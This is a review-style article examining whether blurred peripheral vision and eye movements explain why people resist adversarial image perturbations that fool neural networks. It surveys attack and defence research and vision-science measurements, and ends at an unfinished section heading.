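# Peripheral vision, eye movements and human resistance to adversarial images

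## Adversarial perturbations and the belief that people are immune

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are changes to photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a picture of a panda that an image-recognition network classified correctly and shifted its pixel values by roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The network labelled the altered picture a gibbon, though to a person it looks the same as the original.

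Two common explanations for why people cope with adversarial perturbations that fool neural networks concern the eye. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and people move their eyes around a scene instead of taking it in as one fixed grid of pixels. Whether either explanation works depends on how the perturbations arise and on what exactly people are supposed to be immune to.

### How an attack finds a perturbation

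An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for every category on a fixed list. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Most of the research uses two collections of labelled pictures: ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, whose 32-by-32-pixel pictures show ten kinds of thing, such as horses, ships and frogs. Training sets the classifier's internal weights by gradient descent. A program calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the classifier's error (the list of these effects is the gradient), adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error, and repeats.

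An attack uses the same method as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that any change to the image, such as a little more red in one pixel, slightly changes the output probabilities. The gradient gives the direction and size of that effect for every pixel at once, and the attacker adjusts all the pixels accordingly. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct category, and any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen category. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) use a picture of a vase as an example in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*. A targeted attack on that picture might make the network answer "cat", while an untargeted attack aims for any answer except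 "vase".

Without a limit, this procedure could change the whole picture, so attackers usually cap the amount by which any pixel value may change. This cap is written ε (epsilon). If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, then at ε = 8 its red value must stay between 112 and 128, its green between 56 and 72, and its blue between 192 and 208. The same cap applies to every pixel, and the attack typically changes all of them. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1, which makes the same cap 8/255, or about 0.031.

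The simplest attack takes a single step. If x is the image and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, the perturbed image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method, named by Goodfellow and colleagues, determines whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error more, then changes the value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, a stronger version, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

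Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter. Much of what a network computes behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs. If a sum has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε × m × n. The total shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if ε stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all of similar size, they typically shift the sum by only about ε × m × √n. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, that is about 390 times less. So a network that works well despite random speckle can fail on a pattern that looks like the same speckle to a person.

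### Attackers' access, and defences that only seem to work

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another system. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often, which Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to networks learning similar weights when they train on the same task. A perturbation computed against several networks at once is more likely to work on a new one. Transfer attacks are still weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. This difference matters for attacks on people, which have to rely on transfer.

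They built the classifier by adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarially perturbed images so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as a contest between two searches:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any perturbation δ within ε ]

where y is the correct label. The inner search finds the most damaging perturbation of each training picture, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the network does as well as possible even then. This is the most dependable defence known for networks, and it remains partial. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack at ε = 8. On unaltered pictures it reaches 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so the resistance comes at a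 price. For ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list two leading models at 60% and 62% under attack, with ε at only 4.

Many other defences have looked better than this and then failed, usually because of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust only because the attack cannot obtain useful gradients. The model's vulnerabilities remain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. They also listed warning signs. One is a transfer attack that beats a white-box attack. Another is a success rate below 100% when the attacker may change the pixels without limit. Every classifier should fail under those conditions, so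 a lower rate means the attack is flawed.

A more recent defence that borrows from human vision, "ensemble everything everywhere", shows a network noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions from several of its layers. It kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced the combining step with a simple average when computing the attack and averaged the gradients over the random noise, which reduced accuracy to 11%. They advise that arguments from the human visual system can help build intuition for a defence but are not reliable evidence that it works. Any model that uses a blurred periphery or several glances needs the same kind of testing.

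### How the belief took hold

The belief that people are immune to adversarial images began as a remark about how the images looked. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues recalled that the altered ImageNet pictures were so close to the originals that the human eye could not tell them apart. In their own paper, they also altered handwritten digits with clearly visible perturbations of a quarter of the full brightness range. The paper noted that people could still read these digits without difficulty, while one kind of network got 89.4% of them wrong.

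Neither remark came from an experiment on people, and for these pictures it hardly seemed to need one. Later papers repeated the point as background. Mądry and colleagues called the change "imperceptible to a human", and Athalye and colleagues wrote that two images this close appear visually identical. By 2018 the remark had grown into a claim about human perception in general. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave it as the "current understanding" that adversarial examples of the kind that transfer between models have no effect on human vision, and added that nobody had yet investigated the matter thoroughly. (They then did, with very brief glimpses, and found an effect.)

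The belief that people are immune persisted after the first evidence against it. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) still described a general belief that primate vision is the gold standard of robustness and that networks that copy it will be robust too. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues again introduced adversarial perturbations as changes that leave an image looking the same to people. That is a fair description of many images, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that people are immune.

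### Three claims under one word

"Immune" can mean that people do not notice the perturbation, that they notice it but still name the object correctly, or that it does not shift their judgement at all. These claims need different experiments, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on more than ε. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that handle both pictures and text, includes a small study in which participants looked for tampering in 50 pictures, half of them perturbed. They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. Some of these flags were surely guesses, since people also judged the clean pictures less accurately at the lower setting. In a second test, ten participants saw 40 pictures and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed, without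 knowing that all 40 were. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack method and only about 30% of those from two others, although all had the same limit of ε = 16. Attacks with no pixel limit are even easier to notice. *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark with more than 30,000 ratings from online participants, found that people easily pick out images whose makers had described them as imperceptible.

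When researchers call people immune to adversarial perturbations, most seem to mean that people still give the right label. This holds up well as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, begin by describing adversarial attacks as ones that humans are robust to. They then showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had defeated their best adversarially trained network at the standard perturbation size of ε = 8, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy on attacked pictures levels off near 90%. The study was small and CIFAR-10 pictures are very coarse, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

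Adversarial perturbations can shift people's judgement, so the strongest claim of human immunity, that judgement does not shift at all, is false as a general statement. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small but reliable shift in people's forced choices even at ε = 2. People chose the attacker's way 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.3% for a neural network that the attacker had no access to. A person can therefore fail to notice a perturbation, name the object correctly, and still lean very slightly in the direction the attacker chose. An explanation of human resistance has to account for the large difference between 52% and 85.3%, but it cannot be that the perturbation never reaches the brain, because then people's choices would not shift at all.

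### What counts as a mistake, and a brain without gradients

An adversarial example is an input that somebody designed to cause a mistake, and the perturbation can be visible to people. Elsayed and colleagues call the belief that it must be invisible a common misunderstanding. If it had to be invisible, adversarial examples for people could not exist, because changing how a person identifies an object means changing what that person perceives. Defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement would also rule them out, since people would then be right by definition. They point out that whether a number is prime has a correct answer, even if people in a hurry get it wrong.

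The correct answer is harder to define for pictures than for numbers, because a perturbed photograph no longer shows any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) therefore use the label people gave the clean picture, assuming that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows. An unhurried person can check this assumption when the observers being tested are hurried, but nobody can check it when the observers are unhurried too. Elsayed and colleagues concede that testing unhurried observers would take a better source of truth than human labelling. The same problem affects the 10% of attacked pictures that people got wrong in Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues treat these pictures as invalid because the original label no longer fits, but they also present some of them as proof that subtle attacks carry over to people, so how immune people appear to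 be depends partly on which description one accepts.

The other difficulty is practical. To attack a network, a program uses all of its weights to compute how each pixel affects the output, and nobody has the weights of a brain. Trying random perturbations instead would take too long, because an image has so many pixels that an experiment can test only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Researchers can, however, attack a network that stands in for the brain. Guo and colleagues fitted one to the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. They computed perturbations on the fitted network, showed the pictures to a monkey, refitted the network to the new recordings, and repeated this for six days. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the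 sixth. Because a better stand-in gave a stronger attack, Guo and colleagues treat their measurements as a lower bound on the neurons' true sensitivity. Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, objected that sensitive single neurons do not show that perception as a whole is fragile. That seems right, so testing whether human perception is fragile requires measuring people's behaviour.

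Every adversarial test on a person is therefore some form of transfer attack, whereas the dramatic failures of networks mostly come from white-box attacks, so the usual comparison between them is uneven. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack breaks a defence, while its defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nobody has come near showing that for human vision. People may be far more robust than networks, or they may have weak spots of their own that perturbations computed on networks do not hit, a possibility that Elsayed and colleagues leave open for people with unlimited time. The two cases would look much alike from the outside because attackers lack useful gradients, which is also why a defence with masked gradients looks strong.

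Human vision resolves fine detail only around the fovea, the small central part of the retina. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the eye would therefore filter out any perturbation that requires sharp peripheral vision to detect. People also explore a scene with saccades, rapid eye movements that bring one part after another to the fovea, whereas a standard classifier computes its answer from a single static image. A rival view holds that neither difference matters much, because people's resistance comes from richer experience, an understanding of objects in space or the brain's feedback connections, and is weaker than the word "immune" implies.

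## The argument from blurred peripheral vision

Whether a blurred periphery could protect people from adversarial perturbations depends on how quickly vision worsens away from the centre of gaze. Vision scientists measure distance from the centre of gaze, called eccentricity, in degrees of visual angle. On a screen 61 cm away, one degree is slightly more than a centimetre. The fovea is about 5° across, but researchers often use "foveal vision" to mean only the central degree or so, the part people point at whatever they are looking at.

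### From the retina to the cortex

Cones, the light-sensitive cells used for daylight and colour vision, are most densely packed at the centre of the fovea. Their density falls about 3.5-fold within the central degree and another tenfold between 1° and 20°, according to *Asymmetries around the visual field* (2022). Further from the centre, the cones are wider, and rods, which work in dim light, take up space between them.

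Ganglion cells, which carry the eye's signals to the brain, add to the imbalance. At the very centre of the retina there are about two for every cone, so the signals of neighbouring cones can stay separate. Further out, each ganglion cell pools the signals of several cones. *Peripheral vision and pattern recognition* (Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner, 2011) cites measurements of the receptive field, the patch of the visual field that a cell responds to. For one type of ganglion cell, the centre of this field widened from 0.1° at the fovea to 1.2° at an eccentricity of 30°.

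The brain devotes far more cortex to the centre of gaze than to the periphery. Cortical magnification is the width of cortex, in millimetres, that handles one degree of the visual field. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive the eyes' signals, it works out at 23 mm per degree at the centre of gaze, 2.2 mm at 7° and less than 1 mm at 20°, based on one set of estimates that Strasburger and colleagues list.

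Much of what the periphery loses is therefore a matter of scale, and making things bigger restores it. *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity* (2023) measured contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the faintest contrast a person can detect. People were as sensitive at 6° as at 2° once the experimenters had enlarged the patterns to make up for the smaller share of cortex. This area is contested, and Strasburger and colleagues mention a survey that lists 46 reports of a steeper decline than such scaling allows. If the scaling account is even roughly right, a blurred periphery offers little protection against a coarse perturbation, so the argument has to be about fine ones.

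### How fast acuity falls

Researchers often measure acuity with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. The narrowest stripe a person can resolve, S, grows roughly in a straight line with eccentricity, E:

S = S₀ × (1 + E/E₂)

S₀ is the narrowest resolvable stripe at the centre of gaze, and E₂ is the eccentricity at which that width has doubled. For gratings, Strasburger and colleagues list values of E₂ from about 2.5° to 3.0°, and an S₀ of about 0.6 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). With E₂ at 2.7°, the narrowest stripe is 0.6 arcminutes at the centre, 1.2 at 2.7°, 1.8 at 5.4° and 2.4 at 8.1°. The constants differ between tasks. For judging whether two line segments are aligned, E₂ is only about 0.6° to 0.8°, so this skill worsens much closer to the centre of gaze. The straight line is an approximation that works best in the central part of the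 visual field. Hermann Aubert and Carl Foerster, who made the first extensive measurements in 1857, found a steeper rise further out.

Acuity in cycles per degree is the inverse of this width. One cycle is a light stripe plus a dark one, so stripes of 0.6 arcminutes make 50 cycles per degree, and the rule becomes 50 / (1 + E/2.7). Acuity is therefore 50 at the centre, 25 at 2.7°, 17 at 5.4° and 12.5 at 8.1°, a steep drop that gradually levels off. Elsayed and colleagues wrote loosely that resolution "falls off linearly" with eccentricity, but the formula they used to imitate the eye's blur correctly makes the smallest resolvable distance grow in proportion to eccentricity, up to a limit. If acuity itself fell in a straight line from 50 to 25 over the first 2.7°, people would be blind to all detail at 5.4°.

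*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) says instead that the fidelity of peripheral vision "decreases exponentially". For acuity, this exaggerates the loss. If acuity halved every 2.7°, people would resolve 0.3 cycles per degree at 20°, while the straight-line rule for stripe width gives about 6. Vision scientists have made the same mistake. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) quotes a published statement that one kind of threshold doubles every 0.1°, which would make it 1,024 times as large at 1°. The intended meaning was that the threshold increases by its value at the center of gaze every 0.1°, which makes it 11 times as large at 1°.

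There is, however, a related quantity that does fall exponentially. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, fitted their measurements with a model that can be written as

ln C = ln C₀ − k × (1 + aE) × f

where C is contrast sensitivity, f is the fineness of the pattern in cycles per degree, C₀ is the sensitivity to very coarse patterns, and k and a are fitted constants. For a pattern of fixed fineness, C falls exponentially as E grows. For a pattern of fixed contrast, the finest visible f falls as the inverse of a straight line, just as in the older rule. So "exponentially" is a fair description of how a given fine pattern fades from view, though not of acuity.

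Ashraf and colleagues measured the limits of visible detail on a screen that slid towards or away from the viewer, which changes the number of pixels per degree smoothly. Their 18 participants could see black-and-white detail up to 94 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze, 41 at 10° and 21 at 20°, a gentler decline than the older constants give. (It takes two pixels to draw one cycle, so the limits in cycles per degree are half these.) Colour detail faded faster. The limits were 89, 18 and 7 pixels per degree for red-green patterns, and 53, 11 and 5 for yellow-violet patterns. An attack changes the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so part of a perturbation is a change in colour, and the eye loses fine colour detail sooner than fine black-and-white detail. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* (2026), a paper on how people search a display, cites evidence that colour in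 larger patches can remain available out to 40° or more.

### The eye as a filter

A standard classifier receives the whole image at the same resolution, while the human eye sees less detail in the periphery than at the fovea. Elsayed and colleagues argue that a perturbation the eye cannot resolve in the periphery can have no effect on perception.

In the strongest version of the argument, an attack needs a great many tiny pixel changes to add up, but the eye averages over neighbouring points in the periphery. If the perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the next, most of it cancels out before any signal leaves the eye, and only the pixels near the centre of gaze still contribute. In a picture 14.2° wide, a fovea 5° across covers about a tenth of the area, so most of the attack would be lost.

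This explanation is attractive because it assumes little about the brain. Even if the visual cortex were as vulnerable to adversarial images as an artificial network, people would still be safe from any part of a perturbation that the eye had already discarded.

The argument is also limited because an attacker who knows about the blur can allow for it. Elsayed and colleagues did this by placing a simulation of the blur in front of the networks they attacked, so that a perturbation had to survive the blur to work. At best, the eye filters out perturbations that an attacker computed without accounting for the blur, though most perturbations are of this kind.

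### The eye as a teacher

Shah and Raj propose instead that constant exposure to blurry, low-quality input from the periphery trains the visual system to cope without fine detail. People see the same kinds of object sharply at one moment and blurrily at the next, and have to recognise them either way. They hypothesise that this makes human vision insensitive to the textures and other fine patterns that adversarial attacks exploit. They point out that people can sort objects in the periphery into broad categories quite accurately, while a little blur or noise can ruin the accuracy of an otherwise good network.

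Unlike the filter argument, this version predicts that people should resist the perturbation even when they look straight at a picture small enough to fall entirely on the fovea. The filter offers no protection there, but people should still resist the perturbation if they have learned to do without fine patterns.

The plausible version of this claim is that people do not depend on fine patterns to recognize what kind of object they are looking at. They have not learned to ignore fine detail altogether, because they can read small print.

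Shah and Raj tested the idea on networks and found that training on pictures with a blurred and less colourful periphery made them harder to fool. A result like this can show that such training is enough to produce some resistance. It is much harder to find out whether people acquired their resistance the same way, because everybody with healthy eyes has a blurred periphery, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

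### How much detail a picture really loses

The filter argument is easier to check because it reduces to arithmetic. It is also easy to overrate, partly because of how textbooks illustrate peripheral vision. A popular illustration is a chart that Stuart Anstis published in 1974, with rings of letters that get larger towards the outside. Strasburger points out that textbooks usually print a version with letters ten times the smallest readable size, which exaggerates the loss of acuity tenfold.

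Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures 15.24 cm wide from 61 cm away, so each picture spanned 14.2° of the visual field. If such a picture is 256 pixels wide, it has 18 pixels per degree, and the finest detail it can show along a row or column is 9 cycles per degree. A person who looks at the middle sees the side edges at an eccentricity of 7.1° and the corners at 10°.

A rough calculation might assume that the fovea resolves 40 cycles per degree and that acuity halves at 2°. At the side edge, that leaves 40 / (1 + 7.1/2), or about 9 cycles per degree, which is all the detail the picture has. Measured constants are kinder to the eye:

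| Finest visible detail, in cycles per degree | Centre | Side edge (7.1°) | Corner (10°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough figures above | 40 | 9 | 7 |
| Grating constants in Strasburger and colleagues | 50 | 14 | 11 |
| Ashraf and colleagues, black-white | 47 | 24 | 20 |
| Ashraf and colleagues, red-green | 44 | 12 | 9 |
| Ashraf and colleagues, yellow-violet | 26 | 7 | 5 |

(The side-edge values for Ashraf and colleagues depend on the straight-line rule holding between their measurements at 0° and 10°.) Acuity alone filters out very little of a picture like this. According to both sets of measured constants, the eye can resolve all the black-and-white detail, even in the corners. It can also resolve the red-green detail, but only just. The only clear loss is the finest yellow-violet detail beyond about 5°.

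The argument is much stronger when the same width contains 1,024 pixels. The finest detail is then 36 cycles per degree, which the eye can resolve only within about 1° of the centre of gaze on the older constants, or 2.3° on the newer ones. The finest detail is lost over more than 90% of the picture, but coarser detail can still be seen. If a perturbation had equal strength at all spatial frequencies, about 12% of its power would survive at the side edges on the older constants and about 36% on the newer ones.

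Moving closer to the screen does surprisingly little to change this. It makes every pixel larger to the eye, but it also pushes the edges of the picture further into the periphery, and for large pictures the two effects almost cancel. On the older constants, the dividing line is at about 540 pixels. A person looking at the middle of a narrower picture can get close enough to resolve its finest detail all the way to the sides, and for a wider one no distance is close enough. (On the newer constants the line is nearer 1,450 pixels. Both figures stretch the straight-line rule further than it should really go.)

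The images in most adversarial research, such as the 32-pixel images in CIFAR-10 and the 224-pixel inputs to many ImageNet classifiers, are well below either threshold. With the older constants, a 224-pixel image needs to be only about 4° wide, or 4 cm on a screen 61 cm away, for the eye to resolve all of its black-and-white detail out to the side edges. Limited peripheral acuity is therefore mostly irrelevant for the images that gave people their reputation for immunity.

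### Allowing for faint perturbations

This calculation understates the case for the filter argument in one respect, because the acuity figures come from high-contrast patterns and adversarial perturbations are faint. At ε = 8, the strongest possible stripes around a middle grey of 128 alternate between pixel values of 120 and 136. Their contrast is about 6% in pixel values but about 14% in the light the screen emits, because the brightness of a typical screen rises faster than its pixel values. At ε = 2, the contrast in light is only about 3.4%.

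The model from Ashraf and colleagues gives a way to correct for this. Rearranged, it gives the finest visible detail at contrast c:

f = ln(c × C₀) / (k × (1 + aE))

Contrast appears only in the numerator and eccentricity only in the denominator, so lower contrast lowers the limit on visible detail by the same factor at the centre of gaze as at the edges. If C₀ is 200, a round number chosen for illustration, people can just see a very coarse pattern at 0.5% contrast. The limit is then about 63% of its full-contrast value at ε = 8 and about 36% at ε = 2.

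At the side edge of the 256-pixel picture, the eye would then resolve between 9 and 15 cycles per degree at ε = 8, depending on the acuity constants, and between 5 and 9 at ε = 2. The picture's finest detail is 9 cycles per degree, so the filter still removes almost nothing at ε = 8. At ε = 2 it begins to remove fine detail, and with the older constants the finest detail disappears beyond about 3° from the centre of gaze.

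These figures could be too high or too low. A real perturbation spreads its contrast over many levels of fineness, so each component is fainter than the stripes in this example, and detail in the photograph can hide it further. But the visual system can combine weak evidence over an area, which could make the perturbation easier to see.

Even at ε = 2, much of the perturbation remains after peripheral blur. On the least favourable estimate, the eye still resolves 5 cycles per degree at the side edge of the picture, and about a quarter of an evenly spread perturbation is coarser than that. At the centre of gaze, the limit is about 17 or 18 cycles per degree, nearly twice as fine as the finest detail in the picture. So if people fail to see a faint perturbation while looking straight at it, peripheral blur cannot be the reason. The cause must be the perturbation's low contrast, the way the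 photograph hides it, or later processing in the brain.

Attacks differ in how much of the perturbation is coarse enough to survive peripheral blur. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their perturbations often broke up the edges of objects with patterns of medium fineness, or changed an object's texture. This is about what one would expect, because they had computed the perturbations to survive blur, but it shows that such perturbations exist.

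### Crowding

Vision scientists have known for a long time that peripheral vision is not a blurred version of central vision, although the discussion so far and the filter argument both treat it as one. In 1857, Aubert and Foerster noticed that when two black points in the periphery are too close together to tell apart, people see something black with no definite shape rather than a single merged point. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin wrote in 1976 that things away from his gaze did not seem out of focus, and that it was "as if somehow they lose the quality of form".

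The main reason is crowding, in which neighbouring objects or details make something unrecognisable even though it is large enough to resolve. Strasburger illustrates this with a painted duck. Viewers can tell which way a lone duck faces from the corner of the eye, but not when other ducks surround it, even if its size and eccentricity stay the same.

Crowding occurs when the gap between an object and its neighbours is less than a critical distance of about half the object's eccentricity (Bouma's law). The fraction varies from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between tasks, and the way the neighbours group can weaken crowding or even reverse it. Even so, the critical distance grows about 30 times as fast with eccentricity as the smallest resolvable detail does. At the side edge of the 14.2° picture, the eye can resolve stripes about 0.04° wide, but objects can crowd each other up to about 3.5° apart, a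 quarter of the picture's width.

This interference happens in the cortex. Pelli and Tillman (2008), in *The uncrowded window of object recognition*, calculated that the critical distance corresponds to 6 mm on the surface of the primary visual cortex, whatever the eccentricity. Strasburger notes, however, that this does not hold in the fovea.

Crowding suggests another version of the filter argument. An adversarial perturbation, unlike random speckle, depends on its exact arrangement. If peripheral vision loses the exact positions of details, it could make a perturbation ineffective even when the details themselves can be resolved. But the original argument appealed mainly because the eye would discard the perturbation before the brain got involved. Here, the protection would instead come from processing in the cortex, which might have weaknesses of its own.

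### Images that differ but look the same

Peripheral vision loses a great deal of information but still supports a broad range of visual tasks (Rosenholtz, 2016), so if crowding scrambles the arrangement of details, something else must survive. A leading idea is that the brain keeps summary statistics. For each patch of the periphery, it records properties such as the contrast at each orientation and how features tend to occur together, but not exactly where each feature is. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes one such theory, the Texture Tiling Model, in which the patches get larger with eccentricity.

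Such theories predict that two images with the same statistics should look identical, however much their pixels differ, because the brain keeps only the statistics. Physically different images that look the same are called metamers. In *Metamers of the ventral stream* (2011), Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli used a model of this kind to make some. People who saw the images briefly, with their gaze fixed, could not tell them apart, even though objects away from the centre of gaze can be badly scrambled in such images.

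Metamers are close to the reverse of adversarial examples, because the pixels change a great deal and the person notices nothing. If people can overlook such large rearrangements in the periphery, they quite plausibly overlook many adversarial perturbations there too.

People may still notice other changes in the periphery. Freeman and Simoncelli designed their changes to preserve the image statistics, but nothing constrains an attack to do so. A perturbation that makes a patch of smooth skin slightly more like fur changes the statistics of that patch, which peripheral vision is supposed to preserve. On this account, people should be sensitive to some faint peripheral changes and blind to some large ones, which is very different from the effect of a simple blur.

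An experiment by Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues (2025), in *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff*, partly supports this view. They scrambled images by shifting pixels locally, which changes their arrangement but keeps the overall mix of pixel values about the same. Participants kept their eyes on a fixed point while three images, two of them identical, appeared one after another, centred 6.4° to the right. They then had to pick the odd one out. At every scale of scrambling, people found it harder to detect in pictures of textures than in pictures of scenes with clear edges. A blur of fixed strength doesn't obviously explain this difference. It makes sense if the brain mainly keeps texture statistics, because scrambling a texture mostly gives more of the same texture.

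Mahncke and colleagues then compared how well several models predicted which changes people would notice. A set of texture statistics did better than measures of the strength of detail at each spatial scale, and best overall among the models, but it did much worse than a benchmark that used the experimental settings, such as image type and amount of scrambling. So even the best of these models cannot yet reliably identify the perturbations that peripheral vision would discard.

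## The argument from eye movements and continued looking

The other common explanation for human resistance to adversarial images is that eye movements protect people by giving them many different views of a picture. The blur calculations assume that the viewer looks at the middle of the picture. People do this when an experimenter asks them to, but otherwise they move their eyes about three times a second. These movements are called saccades, and the pauses between them are called fixations. In five seconds a person makes more than a dozen fixations, most of them centred somewhere new, whereas a standard classifier processes the picture only once.

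### How people explore a picture

*Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs* (Cronin, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reports the eye movements of 100 students who looked at 100 photographs for 12 seconds each. The photographs filled a screen 26.5° wide and 20° high. The students began at the centre and stayed there for 285 milliseconds (ms) on average before the first saccade. They made about 33 fixations per photograph, or 2.74 per second, and the average fixation lasted 298 ms. A typical saccade moved the gaze by 4.6°. The first five saccades were longer than the last five (4.9° against 3.5°), so people seem to survey a picture first and then inspect parts of it.

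These figures depend on the material and the task. For web pages, *Similarities and Differences Between Eye and Mouse Dynamics During Web Pages Exploration* reports fixations of 229 ms and saccades of 5.1° when people looked around freely, and 247 ms and 7.4° when they searched for something.

Despite these eye movements, people look directly at only a small part of an image. Cronin and colleagues found that after 12 seconds, the area within a 2° window around every fixation covered only about 13% of the photograph. Gaze is also selective in everyday tasks. Beatson and colleagues show a recording of someone making a peanut butter sandwich, in which nearly all the fixations fall on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands.

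People have to pick each target before they can look straight at it, so they use peripheral vision to find it. Finding the next target may take up part of each fixation. In *How central and peripheral vision influence focal and ambient processing*, fixations lasted 292 ms with a normal view and 261 ms when people could see only the centre.

Where people look depends on what they want to know. Cronin and colleagues describe a classic observation in which a viewer looked all over a painting when asked to remember where the people and objects were, but almost only at faces when asked to estimate the people's ages. The task seems to matter less at the start. Beatson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either the stiffness or the lightness of a soft hanging object. Their first fixations landed near its centre in both cases. Later fixations moved to the parts that were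 informative for the judgement, and these were the ones associated with accurate answers. Someone who can't tell whether an animal is a cat or a dog can move their eyes to its muzzle, which a standard classifier can't do.

People see poorly during a saccade. Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, give several reasons. The image smears across the retina, the clear images before and after the saccade mask the smear, and the visual system actively reduces its sensitivity to contrast. The brain therefore receives something more like a series of stills than a film. If an experimenter deletes or rotates an object during a saccade, people often fail to notice, even when they know something may change.

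The eyes also move within a fixation, drifting slowly and making tiny jumps called microsaccades. *Bayesian Dynamical Modeling of Fixational Eye Movements* (2023) cites evidence that these movements vary with the task and are related to acuity, so they are probably more than muscle noise. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) give the size of microsaccades as 2 to 100 arcminutes. On a 256-pixel picture that spans 14.2°, one pixel covers 3.3 arcminutes, so a microsaccade shifts the picture by about half a pixel to 30 pixels. The standard explanation is that these movements keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust. They built similar jitter into their own network, the defence that Zhang and colleagues later broke.

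### Combining one look with the next

Looking several times is better than looking once only if the brain combines information from the different looks. The best-studied case is a single saccade towards an object, which people see first in peripheral vision and then with the fovea. Experimenters ask participants to judge, for example, the tilt of a pattern from the peripheral preview alone, from the foveal view alone, or from both.

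Stewart and colleagues report that people judge more reliably with the peripheral preview and the foveal view together than with either one alone. Reliability means 1 divided by the variance of a person's estimates, and in the ideal combination the two reliabilities add. If the preview has a reliability of 1 and the foveal view 4, the combined estimate has a reliability of 5, and the preview should get a fifth of the weight. People come close to this ideal in simple tasks, though they give the foveal view slightly too much weight.

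Seeing both views also means seeing the pattern for longer, which alone could explain the benefit. One study in the review checked this by predicting how well people would do with the same total viewing time in a single view. They did worse than predicted when they viewed the pattern across a saccade. Looking again from a new position is therefore different from looking for longer, and for simple patterns it may be less efficient.

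People mostly combine descriptions of an object across eye movements, rather than its pixels. In one experiment, people estimated the number of dots in a cloud that changed from black to white during the saccade. If the brain had overlaid the two images, black and white dots in the same place would have merged into grey, and people would have underestimated the number. Their estimates did not drop, and they still benefited from having two views. This supports the argument from eye movements because it suggests that people judge the object separately at each look, and that the fine pattern of a perturbation does not build up from look to look.

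The memory that links the views is small, however. Beatson and colleagues put it at three or four objects, and Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which keeping even one unrelated item in mind prevented people from combining the views ideally. *Transsaccadic integration relies on a limited memory resource* found that the preview contributed less as the number of items on the screen grew. *Transsaccadic integration benefits are not limited to the saccade target* showed that people can also benefit at places other than the one they are about to look at. But most of these experiments used two views of a simple pattern, which is very different from combining a dozen looks at a photograph.

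### What extra time adds besides new fixations

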